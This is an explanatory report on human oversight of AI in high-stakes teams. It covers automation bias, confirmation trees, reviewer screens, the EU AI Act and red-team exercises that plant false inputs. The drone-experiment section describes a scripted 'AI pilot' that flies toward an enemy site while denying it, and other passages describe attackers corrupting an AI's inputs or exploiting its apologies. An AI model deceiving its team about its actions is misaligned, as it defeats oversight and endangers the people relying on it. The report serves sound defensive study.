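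Reviewers need the authority to override the AI in practice as well as on paper. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the AI should not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure people by how much work they complete. It also recommends that reviewers know they may override the AI, and that their training include cases where the AI is known to be wrong.

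**Feedback** on outcomes doesn't always help people notice a false input. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, reports on experiments by Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist at the University of the Basque Country, and her co-authors. Doctors saw an AI's classification of how sensitive patients were to a treatment, and then saw whether the patients recovered. In one experiment, patients recovered equally often with or without the treatment. The doctors still did not notice that the classification was wrong, and they did no better than members of the public in an earlier study. Someone may therefore need to present the results so that the comparison is obvious, for example by listing how often bridges labelled "open" turned out to be open.

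*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) raises a serious objection to lists like this one. It examined what policies usually mean by "meaningful" oversight, which is that people can override the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on it. It concluded that these requirements either do little to improve decisions or are extremely hard to meet. Many officials can already override an algorithm, and most of the evidence suggests that this does not improve outcomes.

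The objection applies more to authority and skill than to an independent source. A commander with full authority who knew the software well would still approve the north route from that screen, while even one who knew little about the software could reject the route after seeing a photograph of the bridge. Getting the photograph to the commander takes work, so it makes sense to plan the review around a few important decisions.

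### Visible errors that experts leave in place

Experts may not use the right evidence even when it is on the page. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with five answers, a list marking each answer as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the proposed grade was too harsh. Others saw work with only one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the proposed grade was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own grade.

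| Proposed grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" | Same, "AI" | Estimated effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (p = 0.003) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (p = 0.69) |

In the paper's headline result, the AI label made the remaining error 22% larger when the grade was too harsh. That figure is based on an estimate of 0.30 points, adjusted for differences between teachers and regions. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Lenient grades showed no significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise enough to allow an effect of half a point in either direction.

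The size of the error that remained under both labels matters at least as much for a team. The proposed grades were three points off, and the teachers' own grades were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, even though they had the answer in front of them. Some teachers may have disagreed with the researchers about what a fair grade was, and no group graded without a proposal. Still, the teachers seem to have stayed close to the proposed grade whoever had supplied it. A second human reviewer who sees the first one's answer may therefore be little better than one who sees the AI's.

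The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was clear among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree and those who described themselves as good with technology. It was small among older teachers, those without a postgraduate degree and those who did not describe themselves as good with technology. The differences between some of these groups are uncertain, so it would be a mistake to choose reviewers by age. But familiarity with technology evidently does not guarantee good review.

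The reason for the effect is unclear. Goulas and colleagues say teachers let harsh AI grades stand because they thought the AI was competent and responsible. But their paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says telling people that AI can be wrong "is not enough", so the team is developing training that shows them how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong.

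### When the AI explains itself

A natural response is to have the AI give its reasons. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. Their 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether 48 real proposals should go forward in a competition. One group worked without AI, a second saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and a third saw the recommendation with a written explanation.

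People with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations than people without it, especially when it recommended rejection. The most persuasive explanations formed a coherent story across the criteria. Decisions were no better with explanations than with recommendations alone.

Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in the 2026 version of the study, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with explanations did not. Evaluators who read explanations wrongly rejected more good proposals and made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly overrules a mistaken AI. The 2025 version was more favorable to explanations, with both AI groups doing better than people working alone, so the size of the explanations' harmful effect is less certain than its direction.

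*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology company Okoone, puts overall agreement with the AI at about 75% in both groups that saw its recommendations, compared with 54% among people who never saw them. If that is right, the explanations mainly changed which recommendations people followed, a problem that a manager monitoring only the overall agreement rate would have missed.

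In this study, a decision was "wrong" if a panel of four experts disagreed with it, because nobody knew yet which proposals would succeed. Evaluators also had little information beyond the proposal. A bridge is easier to check than a business idea, so an explanation may do less harm if the reviewer has a photograph of the bridge and looks at it.

Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which explanations did not make physicians more accurate but did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. But when the input is false, a fluent account of why the north route is best still relies on the frozen sensor. The AI would help the reviewer more by naming the reading its recommendation depends on and stating what would change the recommendation, because the commander could then check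 that reading.

### Before, during and after the AI's output

The reviewer's place in the sequence determines which errors they can catch. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report on AI agents, distinguishes steering an agent, monitoring it in real time and auditing it afterwards. A similar division works for the convoy team:

| When | What the reviewer does | What it catches | Main weakness |
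|---|---|---|---|
| Before the output | Checks the inputs, or records their own answer first | A false reading, before anyone has built a plan on it | Takes time on every case, including the many where nothing is wrong |
| During the work | Watches the AI's actions and stops it if needed | A change in behaviour, such as a route that keeps switching | A steady false reading produces nothing unusual to see |
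| After the output, before action | Approves or rejects the recommendation | Conclusions that conflict with what the reviewer knows | The reviewer has already seen the AI's answer |
| After the action | Compares decisions with results | Repeated errors, such as a sensor that often fails in floods | Too late for this convoy |

The usual approval button belongs in the third row, which is a poor place to catch a frozen sensor unless the reviewer brings other evidence. Earlier review helps because the reviewer sees the reading as a claim to check, before it becomes a small part of a finished plan, and thinks about the question without the AI's answer in mind. TIME (2026) describes research in which people who had enough time did worse if they used AI at the start of a task than if they thought the problem through first. Those who started with AI remembered less and settled early on the AI's framing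 of the problem.

Real-time monitoring suits errors that a person can watch developing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this being "on the loop". A person "in the loop" approves each decision, while a person "over the loop" reviews overall performance and can cover thousands of decisions but notices individual harm late. Gaube and colleagues argue for several layers of review at once, so that one person corrects single outputs while others look for patterns and redesign the system. In the convoy team, the photo analyst could check the bridge before departure, and the technician could search a month of sensor readings for others that had frozen.

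### The hybrid confirmation tree

A person who records an answer before seeing the AI's still decides alone whether to change it. In the *hybrid confirmation tree*, the method of separate judgements that Berger and colleagues compared with AI advice, a second person decides instead, but only if the first person and the AI disagree. The second person judges the case without having seen either answer.

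Suppose people are right 80% of the time and the AI 85% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and that all their errors are independent:

| First person | AI | How often | What happens | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% | Accepted | 68% |
| Right | Wrong | 0.80 × 0.15 = 12% | Second person is right 80% of the time | 9.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 0.20 × 0.85 = 17% | Second person is right 80% of the time | 13.6% |
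| Wrong | Wrong | 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% | Accepted | 0% |

The total is 91.2%, which is better than either the people or the AI achieved alone. The team needs a second person in 29% of cases (12% + 17%).

Now suppose an attacker has corrupted the AI's input so that the AI is always wrong. The team gets the right answer only if both people are right, which happens in 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% of cases. One person working without AI would be right in 80% of cases. With these numbers, the team does better than one unaided person as long as the AI is right more than half the time.

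The ten datasets, which contain more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks that include finding lesions during colonoscopies and judging news headlines, show the same pattern. Overall, the tree was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. Its advantage came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In those cases, people who saw the AI's advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while the second person independently reached the same correct answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 17 points less accurate than people working without AI, close to the 16 points in the example.

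The tree also did better than AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three of the worse results came from spotting fake hotel reviews. People on their own were right only 51% of the time on that task, so a second person was close to guessing and couldn't reliably settle a disagreement.

Across the datasets, the first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases. If a second person judged only those cases, 100 decisions would need 122 to 149 human judgements. A scarce expert is best used as the second person. In the five datasets where the researchers could rank people by ability, a weak first person paired with a strong second one was 17 percentage points more accurate than the same first person with AI advice. With a weak second person, accuracy was slightly lower than with AI advice.

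Berger and colleagues built the trees by combining answers that people had given separately, so the second person never knew that a case was in dispute. In a real team, that person would know, and might take more care or try to guess what the AI had said.

**Disagreement can also serve as an alarm.** In the example, a corrupted AI raises the share of cases that need a second person from 29% to 80%. If the alarm is set to go off at 12 or more disagreements in 20 decisions, a working AI would trigger it by chance about 0.4% of the time, and an AI that was always wrong would trigger it 99% of the time. But an attacker who corrupted only one important reading would not trigger it.

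This only works if the people have their own evidence. If the first person reads the AI's map, they will agree with it about the bridge every time, and the second person will never hear of the case. For the convoy, the photo analyst should judge the bridge from pictures alone while the AI system judges it from sensors. If they disagree, the radio analyst can call the village before seeing either answer. Where an error could kill people, the team should ask the second person even when the first person and the AI agree, because the same false cue may have misled both.

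### Designing the reviewer's screen and workload

**Displays should show where each item came from and how old it is.** The "F-14" label on the Vincennes's large screen showed neither its source nor its age. The problem is harder to see on the convoy's map, where the frozen sensor keeps resending its last reading with a new timestamp, so a recent message can contain an old reading. The time since something other than the sensor last confirmed the reading is more informative, but a person or a separate system has to record it.

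**Mark items that share a source.** The commander's screen at six in the morning could look like this:

| What the commander sees | Where it comes from | Last confirmed by another source |
|---|---|---|
| Map: north bridge open | North bridge sensor | 17:00 yesterday |
| AI recommendation: go north | North bridge sensor | 17:00 yesterday |
| Radio analyst: "The north looks fine" | The map, so the north bridge sensor | 17:00 yesterday |
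| Photograph, 05:00: possible gap in the north bridge | Drone camera | Not yet |

The first three rows would merge into one, leaving one old claim against one new one. People probably need this help, because the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment treated related evidence as independent, although that experiment did not test source labels. Labels can also be false, since an attacker who can change the reading may be able to change the time beside it, so someone should occasionally trace an item back to its origin by hand.

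Asking for fewer approvals gives the commander time to check each one properly. Suppose the AI system asks the commander to approve 90 changes in a six-hour shift, which allows four minutes each. If a real check takes 12 minutes, the commander can check at most 30 changes, with no time for anything else. If one of the 90 rests on a false input and the commander picks 30 at random, the chance of checking the false one is one in three. It would be better to check the 30 changes that the team could not undo, such as sending trucks onto a bridge.

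Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* similarly argues that people add most when they decide whether to trust the AI, and least when they are asked to check everything. It also recommends rewarding vigilance, since reviewers who get the same reward for approving as for checking will tend to approve. If people review only some decisions, an attacker may target the rest. People, not the AI system, should therefore choose which decisions need review, and they should check a few of the others at random.

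**Recording what the reviewer checked.** In the army briefings that Madison and colleagues describe, subordinates restate their mission and explain their plan, which exposes misunderstandings that a simple "yes" would hide. An approval form could serve the same purpose with a box for one piece of evidence that did not come from the AI. An entry such as "Drone picture, five o'clock" takes a few seconds. A commander who can't fill in the box knows that they are about to approve the sensor's reading without independent evidence.

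**Fit the AI's autonomy to the phase of the work.** Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies and concluded that human-AI teams work best when people can adjust how much they delegate from one phase of a task to the next. The review did not grade the quality of the studies, so this is general guidance. For the convoy, it might mean:

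| Phase | The AI system may do alone | A person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Draft and compare routes | Decide which risks are acceptable |
| Departure | Collect readings and their sources | Confirm the bridge from a source other than its sensor |
| On the road | Halt the trucks for ten minutes | Restart them, turn back or change roads |
| Afterwards | Compile the record | Compare each approval with what happened |

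Halting is usually safer than driving on, so it makes sense to let the AI stop the convoy quickly. But this armed group wants the convoy to stop and could use false alarms to make that happen. With the ten-minute limit, the group could delay the trucks but could not hold them indefinitely without also fooling a person.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for the AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

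- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

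These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not govern a targeting system like Maven.

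Of the five conditions for review, Articles 14 and 26 directly address skill and authority. They do not expressly require the reviewer to have a source of information independent of the AI's inputs. The closest requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, at least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. Even then, both could be looking at the same misleading photograph. A convoy commander with a stop button, good training and a clear warning about automation bias would have most of what Article 14 asks for, but would still need someone to send the picture of the bridge.

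## Testing a team with planted errors and recovering from a false belief

A team can test whether labelling sources, collecting private answers and giving its reviewer evidence such as a photograph actually work by running an exercise in which an examiner plants false information and records what the team does with it. The nearest research equivalent is a pair of experiments led by researchers at Arizona State University, in which two people flew a simulated drone with an AI pilot that sometimes failed and once acted against the team. The exercise and recovery steps below combine findings like these with ordinary reasoning. The evidence on corrections and apologies comes mostly from studies of individuals.

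### Planting the errors

The examiner can take one test item from each row of the entry-point map, since each row describes a way for false information to get in. The team must be able to discover each planted error. If no photograph, call or second sensor could reveal it, the exercise tests the equipment rather than the team. Before the exercise, the examiner writes down who could detect each error, what will count as detection, and how late a detection would still be useful.

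The false items should be mixed in with true ones and kept rare, since members who have found three errors in ten minutes will look much harder for a fourth than they would on an ordinary night. Some of the true items should look suspicious, such as a real call from the bridge warden on an unfamiliar number. Otherwise a team that rejects everything odd would get a perfect score. Members should know that exercises may contain planted errors, but not which ones or when. The test should be run in a simulation, because a planted error in a live mission could put a real truck in the river.

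The examiner also has to ask team members what they believe, because someone with doubts may say nothing. Every 15 minutes, each person can privately answer a few questions about which roads are open and how sure they are. Asking about several roads avoids revealing which one matters.

Suppose the convoy team does a one-hour exercise with five planted items and 40 true ones, and the commander chooses the north road after 30 minutes:

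| Planted item | Time to detection | People who believed it at the worst point (of 3) | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The north bridge sensor repeats an old reading | Not detected | 3 | Trucks go north |
| The AI system uses an outdated weight limit for the hill road | 35 minutes | 2 | None |
| A muffled recording makes one village sound like another | 12 minutes | 1 | None |
| Someone forges a message from the bridge warden | 4 minutes | 1 | None |
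| A photograph of a landslide on the hill road reaches only the photo analyst | 50 minutes | 2 (that the road was clear) | None |

The team detected four of the five planted items (80%), but only two of the five (40%) before the commander chose a road. The two late detections did no harm only because the trucks weren't using the hill road. Counting each item at the moment when the most people believed it, people held nine of the 15 possible false beliefs (60%). The team also rejected six of the 40 true items (15%), including a villager's call reporting that the north bridge was out.

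The average time to detection would be misleading here. It is about 25 minutes for the four items the team found, but it leaves out the frozen sensor, which the team never found. A team could improve that average by never finding the difficult items. The share of items detected before the decision doesn't have this problem because it includes missed items in the total.

### How little a small test can rule out

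Suppose a team catches all 20 planted items over several exercises. A team that misses 14% of such items in the long run would still have a 5% chance of doing this, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. With 95% confidence, the perfect score therefore rules out only miss rates above about 14%. For *n* items and no misses, the upper limit is

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Items planted, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
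|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A team that misses two of 20 has a measured miss rate of 10%, but its true rate could be as high as 28%.

The formula assumes that the items are equally hard and that finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding the next. Twenty items in one morning would break the second assumption, so several short exercises over a few months are better than one long one. The limit also applies only to the kinds of error that the examiner thought of, and an attacker will be looking for others. Small tests are still useful for finding weaknesses; for example, one missed sensor is enough to show that nobody checks the age of a reading.

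### The hijacked AI pilot

The third in a series of drone experiments at Arizona State University tested teams in much this way. A navigator planned the route, a photographer took pictures of targets on the ground, and a pilot flew the aircraft. They communicated only by text chat. The researchers told the navigator and photographer that the pilot was an AI system, but it was an experimenter in another room who followed a script and used a limited vocabulary. This let the researchers decide when the "AI" would fail.

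Each team flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. After a first mission with no failures, every mission included one display failure and one AI failure. In the last ten minutes of the final mission, the pilot flew towards an enemy site while denying that this was the destination. McNeese, Demir and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019), report how often teams coped:

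| Failure | What went wrong | What the team had to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display failure | The pilot or photographer lost flight information from the screen for five to seven minutes | Pass on the missing figures and get a good photograph | 65% |
| AI failure | The pilot misunderstood a message, kept asking for the same information, or flew on before the photograph | Repeat the information or send the pilot back, and get a good photograph | 64% |
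| Hijacking | The pilot flew to a threat site and denied it | Report it to an intelligence contact by chat | 41% |

These figures come from 22 teams, but *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) reports 20, perhaps because the researchers left two teams out of some analyses.

Only nine of the 22 teams dealt with the hijacking, even though the experimenters had pointed out this site to the navigator during training and explained what to do if the aircraft headed for it. Team members could also check the pilot's denial against a screen showing the aircraft's current target and its distance.

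The comparison with the other failures is less certain than the table suggests. Each team faced only one hijacking, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 23% to 61%. The hijacking also called for a report instead of a photograph, and the final mission had a heavier workload than the others, so some teams may have noticed the problem but been too busy to report it. The US Army began funding a project on attacks against human-AI teams in September 2025, which could add to this evidence.

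Over the ten missions, teams got better at overcoming display failures and worse at overcoming AI failures. Every team met the failures in the same order, so the decline could have come from harder AI failures late in the schedule. In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* (2019), Demir, McNeese and colleagues also found that teams handled display failures better than AI failures after accounting for response times. They suggest that a blank display is more obvious than odd behaviour by the AI pilot, that people took longer to identify the pilot's errors, and that some people trusted the pilot too much and let the failure continue.

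Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale between the two sessions. But people answered the second questionnaire after the hijacking, so it doesn't measure how much they trusted the pilot when the hijacking began.

### What the better teams did

Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, sorted 19 of the teams into three groups by performance. The best five teams overcame an average of 1.8 failures per mission, the middle seven 1.43 and the weakest seven 1.15. The sorting used the number of failures overcome, so these averages only describe the groups.

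Their messages may explain this. Lematta counted messages that had new content or went between a new combination of people, leaving out routine messages about photographing targets. The best teams sent about 46 of these per mission, the middle teams 22 and the weakest teams 36. Trying new ways to communicate may have helped the best teams, but the weakest teams also did this more than the middle teams. The difference among the three groups was also of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.053).

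McNeese and colleagues found that people in low-performing teams trusted each other less than people in high-performing teams did. The low trust may have caused the poor performance or resulted from it.

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams* illustrates the difference with plots of just two teams in the final mission. In the strong team, everyone sent more messages during each failure, and the team overcame every failure, including the hijacking. In the weak team, the navigator took no part during the AI failure. The paper measures how repetitive each team's communication was using *determinism*, which is 0% if a pattern never repeats and 100% if it repeats perfectly. The strong team scored 48% and the weak one 54%. The paper calls the strong team's communication "more rigid", although by its own definition a lower score means less rigid. Two teams are also too few to establish whether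 strong teams communicate more rigidly than weak ones.

### Entrainment, and training that uses it

The same paper lists *entrainment*, in which one team member's way of communicating changes how the others communicate, among its most important findings. The second experiment in the series shows how this might work. Ten teams had a software pilot, ten had a randomly chosen person as pilot, and ten had an experienced researcher who asked for information at the right moments. The software could request what it needed but did not supply in time what others needed, and its human teammates also came to ask for information more than they volunteered it. Teams with the researcher overcame more failures than either of the other groups.

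In the convoy team, an AI system that only answers questions could similarly get the analysts into the habit of waiting to be asked. Nobody is likely to ask the photo analyst about a bridge that everyone thinks is open. But the evidence against passive software is limited, because teams with the software pilot overcame failures about as well as teams with the randomly chosen person.

In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tried to train teams through entrainment. Thirty new teams flew five missions with an experimenter again posing as the AI pilot. Ten teams had standard training. Another ten had *coordination training*, a practice mission in which the pilot sent or requested important information after 20 seconds instead of 60. The last ten had *calibration training*, in which the experimenters told people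 that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and encouraged them to repeat messages when it stalled.

| Compared with standard training | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming display and equipment failures | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Overcoming AI failures, including a hijacking | Better (p = 0.024) | No better |
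| Speed at photographing targets | Better (p = 0.007) | No significant difference |
| Information volunteered per request | Higher (p = 0.030) | No significant difference |
| Trust in the pilot after the last mission | No significant difference | Higher (p = 0.002) |

One practice mission with a prompt teammate seems to have changed how people communicated for hours afterwards. But Johnson and colleagues had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with AI failures. Coordination training helped with a different kind of failure than they predicted, and they found no support for their prediction about calibration training. Each group had only ten teams, so the result needs repeating.

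The calibration training also may not have improved calibration. People answered the final trust question after the pilot had failed in four missions in a row, the last time in a hijacking, so lower trust might have been more accurate. The effect appeared on a single question ("I trusted the pilot") but not on a longer questionnaire.

Coordination training would take little effort to try with the convoy team. In practice runs, the AI system could ask "Has anyone seen the north bridge since three?" as soon as it opens a route plan, so the analysts get used to offering that kind of information early.

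### Measuring how fast a team adapts

A score for whether a team overcame a failure doesn't show how the team did so or how long it took. In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience* (2023), Grimm, Gorman and colleagues developed finer measures from the records of both experiments.

Every second, they recorded the state of the whole system, including who was sending messages, which controls people were using and what the aircraft was doing. They then calculated how varied these states had been over the previous two minutes, using *entropy*:

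entropy = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of the two minutes that the system spent in a given state, and the sum covers all states that occurred. Entropy is 0 if the system stays in one state and 2 if it divides its time equally among four. A jump in entropy indicates that the team is reorganising, for example because the photographer has started sending messages through the navigator.

For each failure, Grimm and colleagues measured the time until entropy first became unusually high, peaked, and was last unusually high. They treat these times as the start of a response, the main adaptation and the recovery.

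In both experiments, entropy was higher during failures than during routine flying. The increase was about the same for strong and weak teams, but how quickly they reorganised seemed to matter more. In the second experiment, teams that reorganised sooner during the hijacking were more likely to overcome it. Correlations between time to reorganise and success ranged from −0.38 to −0.47, so speed would account for roughly 15% to 22% of the variation in success.

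However, Grimm and colleagues tested 192 correlations in the first experiment alone, and about ten of those would be statistically significant by chance. Thirty-two were significant, but many overlap, and some went in the opposite direction from what would be expected, with slower teams overcoming more display failures. The method also defines "unusually high" relative to the same failure period, so every failure produces all three times, and even a team that never noticed the problem would get a response time.

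Another measure, the *ground truth resilience score*, compares a team's efficiency on two targets:

score = efficiency on the next target − efficiency on the target with the failure

One team scored 938 out of 1,000 during an AI failure and 974 on the next target, which gives a resilience score of 36. Another scored 622 and then 935, for a resilience score of 313. The second team recovered well, but the first hardly suffered, so a higher score doesn't mean a better team. A team that did badly on both targets would also score near 0. It is therefore necessary to look at both efficiencies:

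| During the failure | On the next target | Description | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Robust | 29 |
| Poor | Good | Recovered | 9 |
| Poor | Poor | Not resilient | 19 |
| Good | Poor | Coped, then declined | 0 |

These are each team's most common results. They add up to 57, although the two experiments had only 52 teams, so some teams may have had two equally common results and been counted twice.

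An examiner can apply the same idea to a convoy team without calculating entropy. The examiner records when someone first questions the false item, when the team changes its plan, and when it is working normally again, then scores the next decision. But these measures only capture visible reactions, and a frozen sensor may not cause any. If nobody questions the bridge shown in green on the map, the team will look stable.

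### Stopping the damage

Suppose the commander sends the trucks north at six, and at twenty past six a call to the village confirms that the bridge is out. The team has to stop the trucks first. It should then take the bridge sensor's reading off the map and keep a copy for the technician. Other sensors that use the same equipment or radio link may have the same fault, so the team should mark their readings as unconfirmed until someone checks them.

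The next job is to find everything that depended on the reading. The entry-point map runs backwards from a decision to its sources, and this search runs forwards from the source to every decision, message and plan that used it. It should start at three o'clock, when the reading went wrong, and not at twenty past six, when the team found out:

| What used the reading | What the team has to do |
|---|---|
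| Hourly summaries at four, five and six | Send a correction to everyone who received them |
| The AI system's recommendation to go north | Run it again without the reading |
| The radio analyst's remark that the north looked fine | Stop counting it as a second source |
| A message that the town's clinic will get its supplies by noon | Give the clinic a new time |

The last row is easy to miss because the message doesn't mention the bridge. A team can make this list in minutes if it recorded the source of each claim as it went, but otherwise it has to rely on memory.

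### Why a correction may not be enough

People often keep using false information after hearing and accepting a correction, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many people remembered the correction but still used the paint or gas to explain features of the fire, such as the thick smoke.

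One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in the story. Without the paint, nothing explains the smoke, and people may prefer a complete but wrong account to an incomplete one. Another is that the false detail comes to mind more easily than the correction. Corrections work better when they supply a replacement. People in the experiment relied less on the paint when the messages gave another cause, such as arson. A replacement usually reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

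A good correction therefore tells people what is true, why they believed otherwise and how the team knows. For example, "The north bridge is out. The sensor froze at three and kept sending the same reading, and the river washed away a span at four. We have a photograph from five and a call from the village." "Ignore the bridge reading" would be a weak correction because it includes none of this. Everyone who got the false report needs the correction, including people who have gone off shift.

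The experiments mostly tested individuals reading short texts, so it is unclear how strong the effect is in a working team. Colleagues might remind each other of the correction, or they might repeat conclusions based on the false report.

The best way to check whether someone still relies on a false belief is to ask an indirect question. The commander will say the bridge is closed if asked directly, but may still say the clinic should expect its supplies at noon, which is only possible over the bridge. The team should also check the AI system's saved summaries and earlier messages, which may still describe the bridge as open, then correct them and recalculate the route. The team should repeat these checks and corrections after an exercise, because people could otherwise carry a planted belief into their real work.

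### Apologies raise trust without fixing anything

Distrust spreads easily by word of mouth, so after a failure the team may reject good information from the rest of the map. Researchers have tested several ways for a machine to repair people's trust, including apologies, explanations, promises and denials.

Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, showed 64 civilians and 65 soldiers videos of two house searches. A small drone flew ahead and advised whether to proceed. On the second floor it missed a danger, either a thief or a smoking bomb that turned out to be defective. For half of the participants, the drone then blamed a faulty camera or camera signal and said, "I am sorry this put you in danger". Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 6, changed as follows:

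| | Before the error | Just after it | After the drone's next advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 |
| Soldiers | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 |

Among civilians, trust rose by 0.80 after an apology and by 0.34 without one. Among soldiers, the apology had no significant effect. Some of them said afterwards that admitting a misjudgement is normal in the army but saying "I am sorry" is not. Civilians' trust also fell less when the drone had included a level of certainty, such as 70%, with its advice.

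Trust did not return to its original level in either group. For a team under threat, it is more worrying that trust rose at all, because an attacker who controlled the drone could apologise just as well. Participants gave the last rating before they knew whether the drone's next advice was right, and nobody had repaired the camera, so they had no evidence that the drone had become more reliable.

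Other research also finds that such methods have limits. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports that combining an explanation with an apology is one of the most effective strategies, and that specific explanations work better than general ones. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a review with mixed results and an experiment in which an explanation that blamed outside factors restored trust best. Teams should be wary of this, because the most persuasive explanation may not be the true one. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, and breaking a promise damages trust more than failing again after a simpler repair.

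A machine should still report its failures. Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, conclude that reporting them is important for calibrating trust, regardless of when the report comes. In the convoy team, the report should state which reading was wrong, when it became wrong, and what else may be affected, because the team can check these details, unlike an expression of regret.

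### When to use the source again

The technician first has to find out why the sensor froze and fix it. The team can then compare its readings with answers that it knows from elsewhere, such as fresh photographs. In the simulation by Wan and colleagues, a member that passed a single bait task got its full trust score back. That is too generous. These are the chances that a source would pass several independent checks in a row:

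| The source is right | One check | Five checks | Ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 90% of the time | 90% | 59% | 35% |

Ten checks will expose a source that is still badly broken, but a source that is wrong a tenth of the time would pass all ten about a third of the time. The checks should also reproduce the conditions of the original failure, because a sensor that stops updating only during floods could pass all ten on a dry day.

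The team can use a source before it is certain the source is reliable, because some uses need less trust than others. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) argues that teams should monitor trust during a mission and keep it sufficient for the situation, instead of repairing it afterwards. The convoy team could keep using the map's hill roads once someone has checked them separately, and at first use the repaired bridge sensor only to decide where to send the drone. The sensor should give correct readings through at least one flood before trucks cross based on its readings alone.
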